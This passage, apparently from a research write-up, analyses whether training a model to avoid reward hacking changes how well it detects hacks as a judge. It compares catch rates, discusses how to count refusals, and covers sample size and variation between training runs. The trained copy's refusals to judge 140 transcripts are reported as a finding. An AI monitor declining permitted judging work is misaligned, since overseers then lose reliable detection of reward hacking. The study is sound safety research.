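| Hacks missed | 100 | 40 |
| Refused to judge | 0 | 140 |
| Share caught, refusals counted as misses | 80% | 64% |
| Share caught, refusals left out | 80% | 89% |

Avoidance training appears to have badly damaged recognition under the first scoring method and improved it under the second. A fairer comparison uses only the 360 transcripts that both copies judged. If the control copy caught 310 of those, or 86 per cent, the trained copy's advantage falls to 3 percentage points, and the training mainly made the model less willing to judge. The researchers would also need the figures for honest transcripts to check for false alarms. They could also compare the copies' ranking scores and critiques,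 and the accuracy of probes trained on each copy.

The test would have to be fairly large. With 500 hacks and about 80 per cent caught, chance alone could produce a difference of 5 percentage points between two equally good judges, although giving both copies the same transcripts reduces this somewhat. Results also vary between training runs. When Quan and colleagues trained their small detector three times with different random seeds, its ranking score on one dataset had a standard deviation of 0.055. Researchers running the test would therefore need several copies of each kind to distinguish the effect of avoidance training from random variation between runs.
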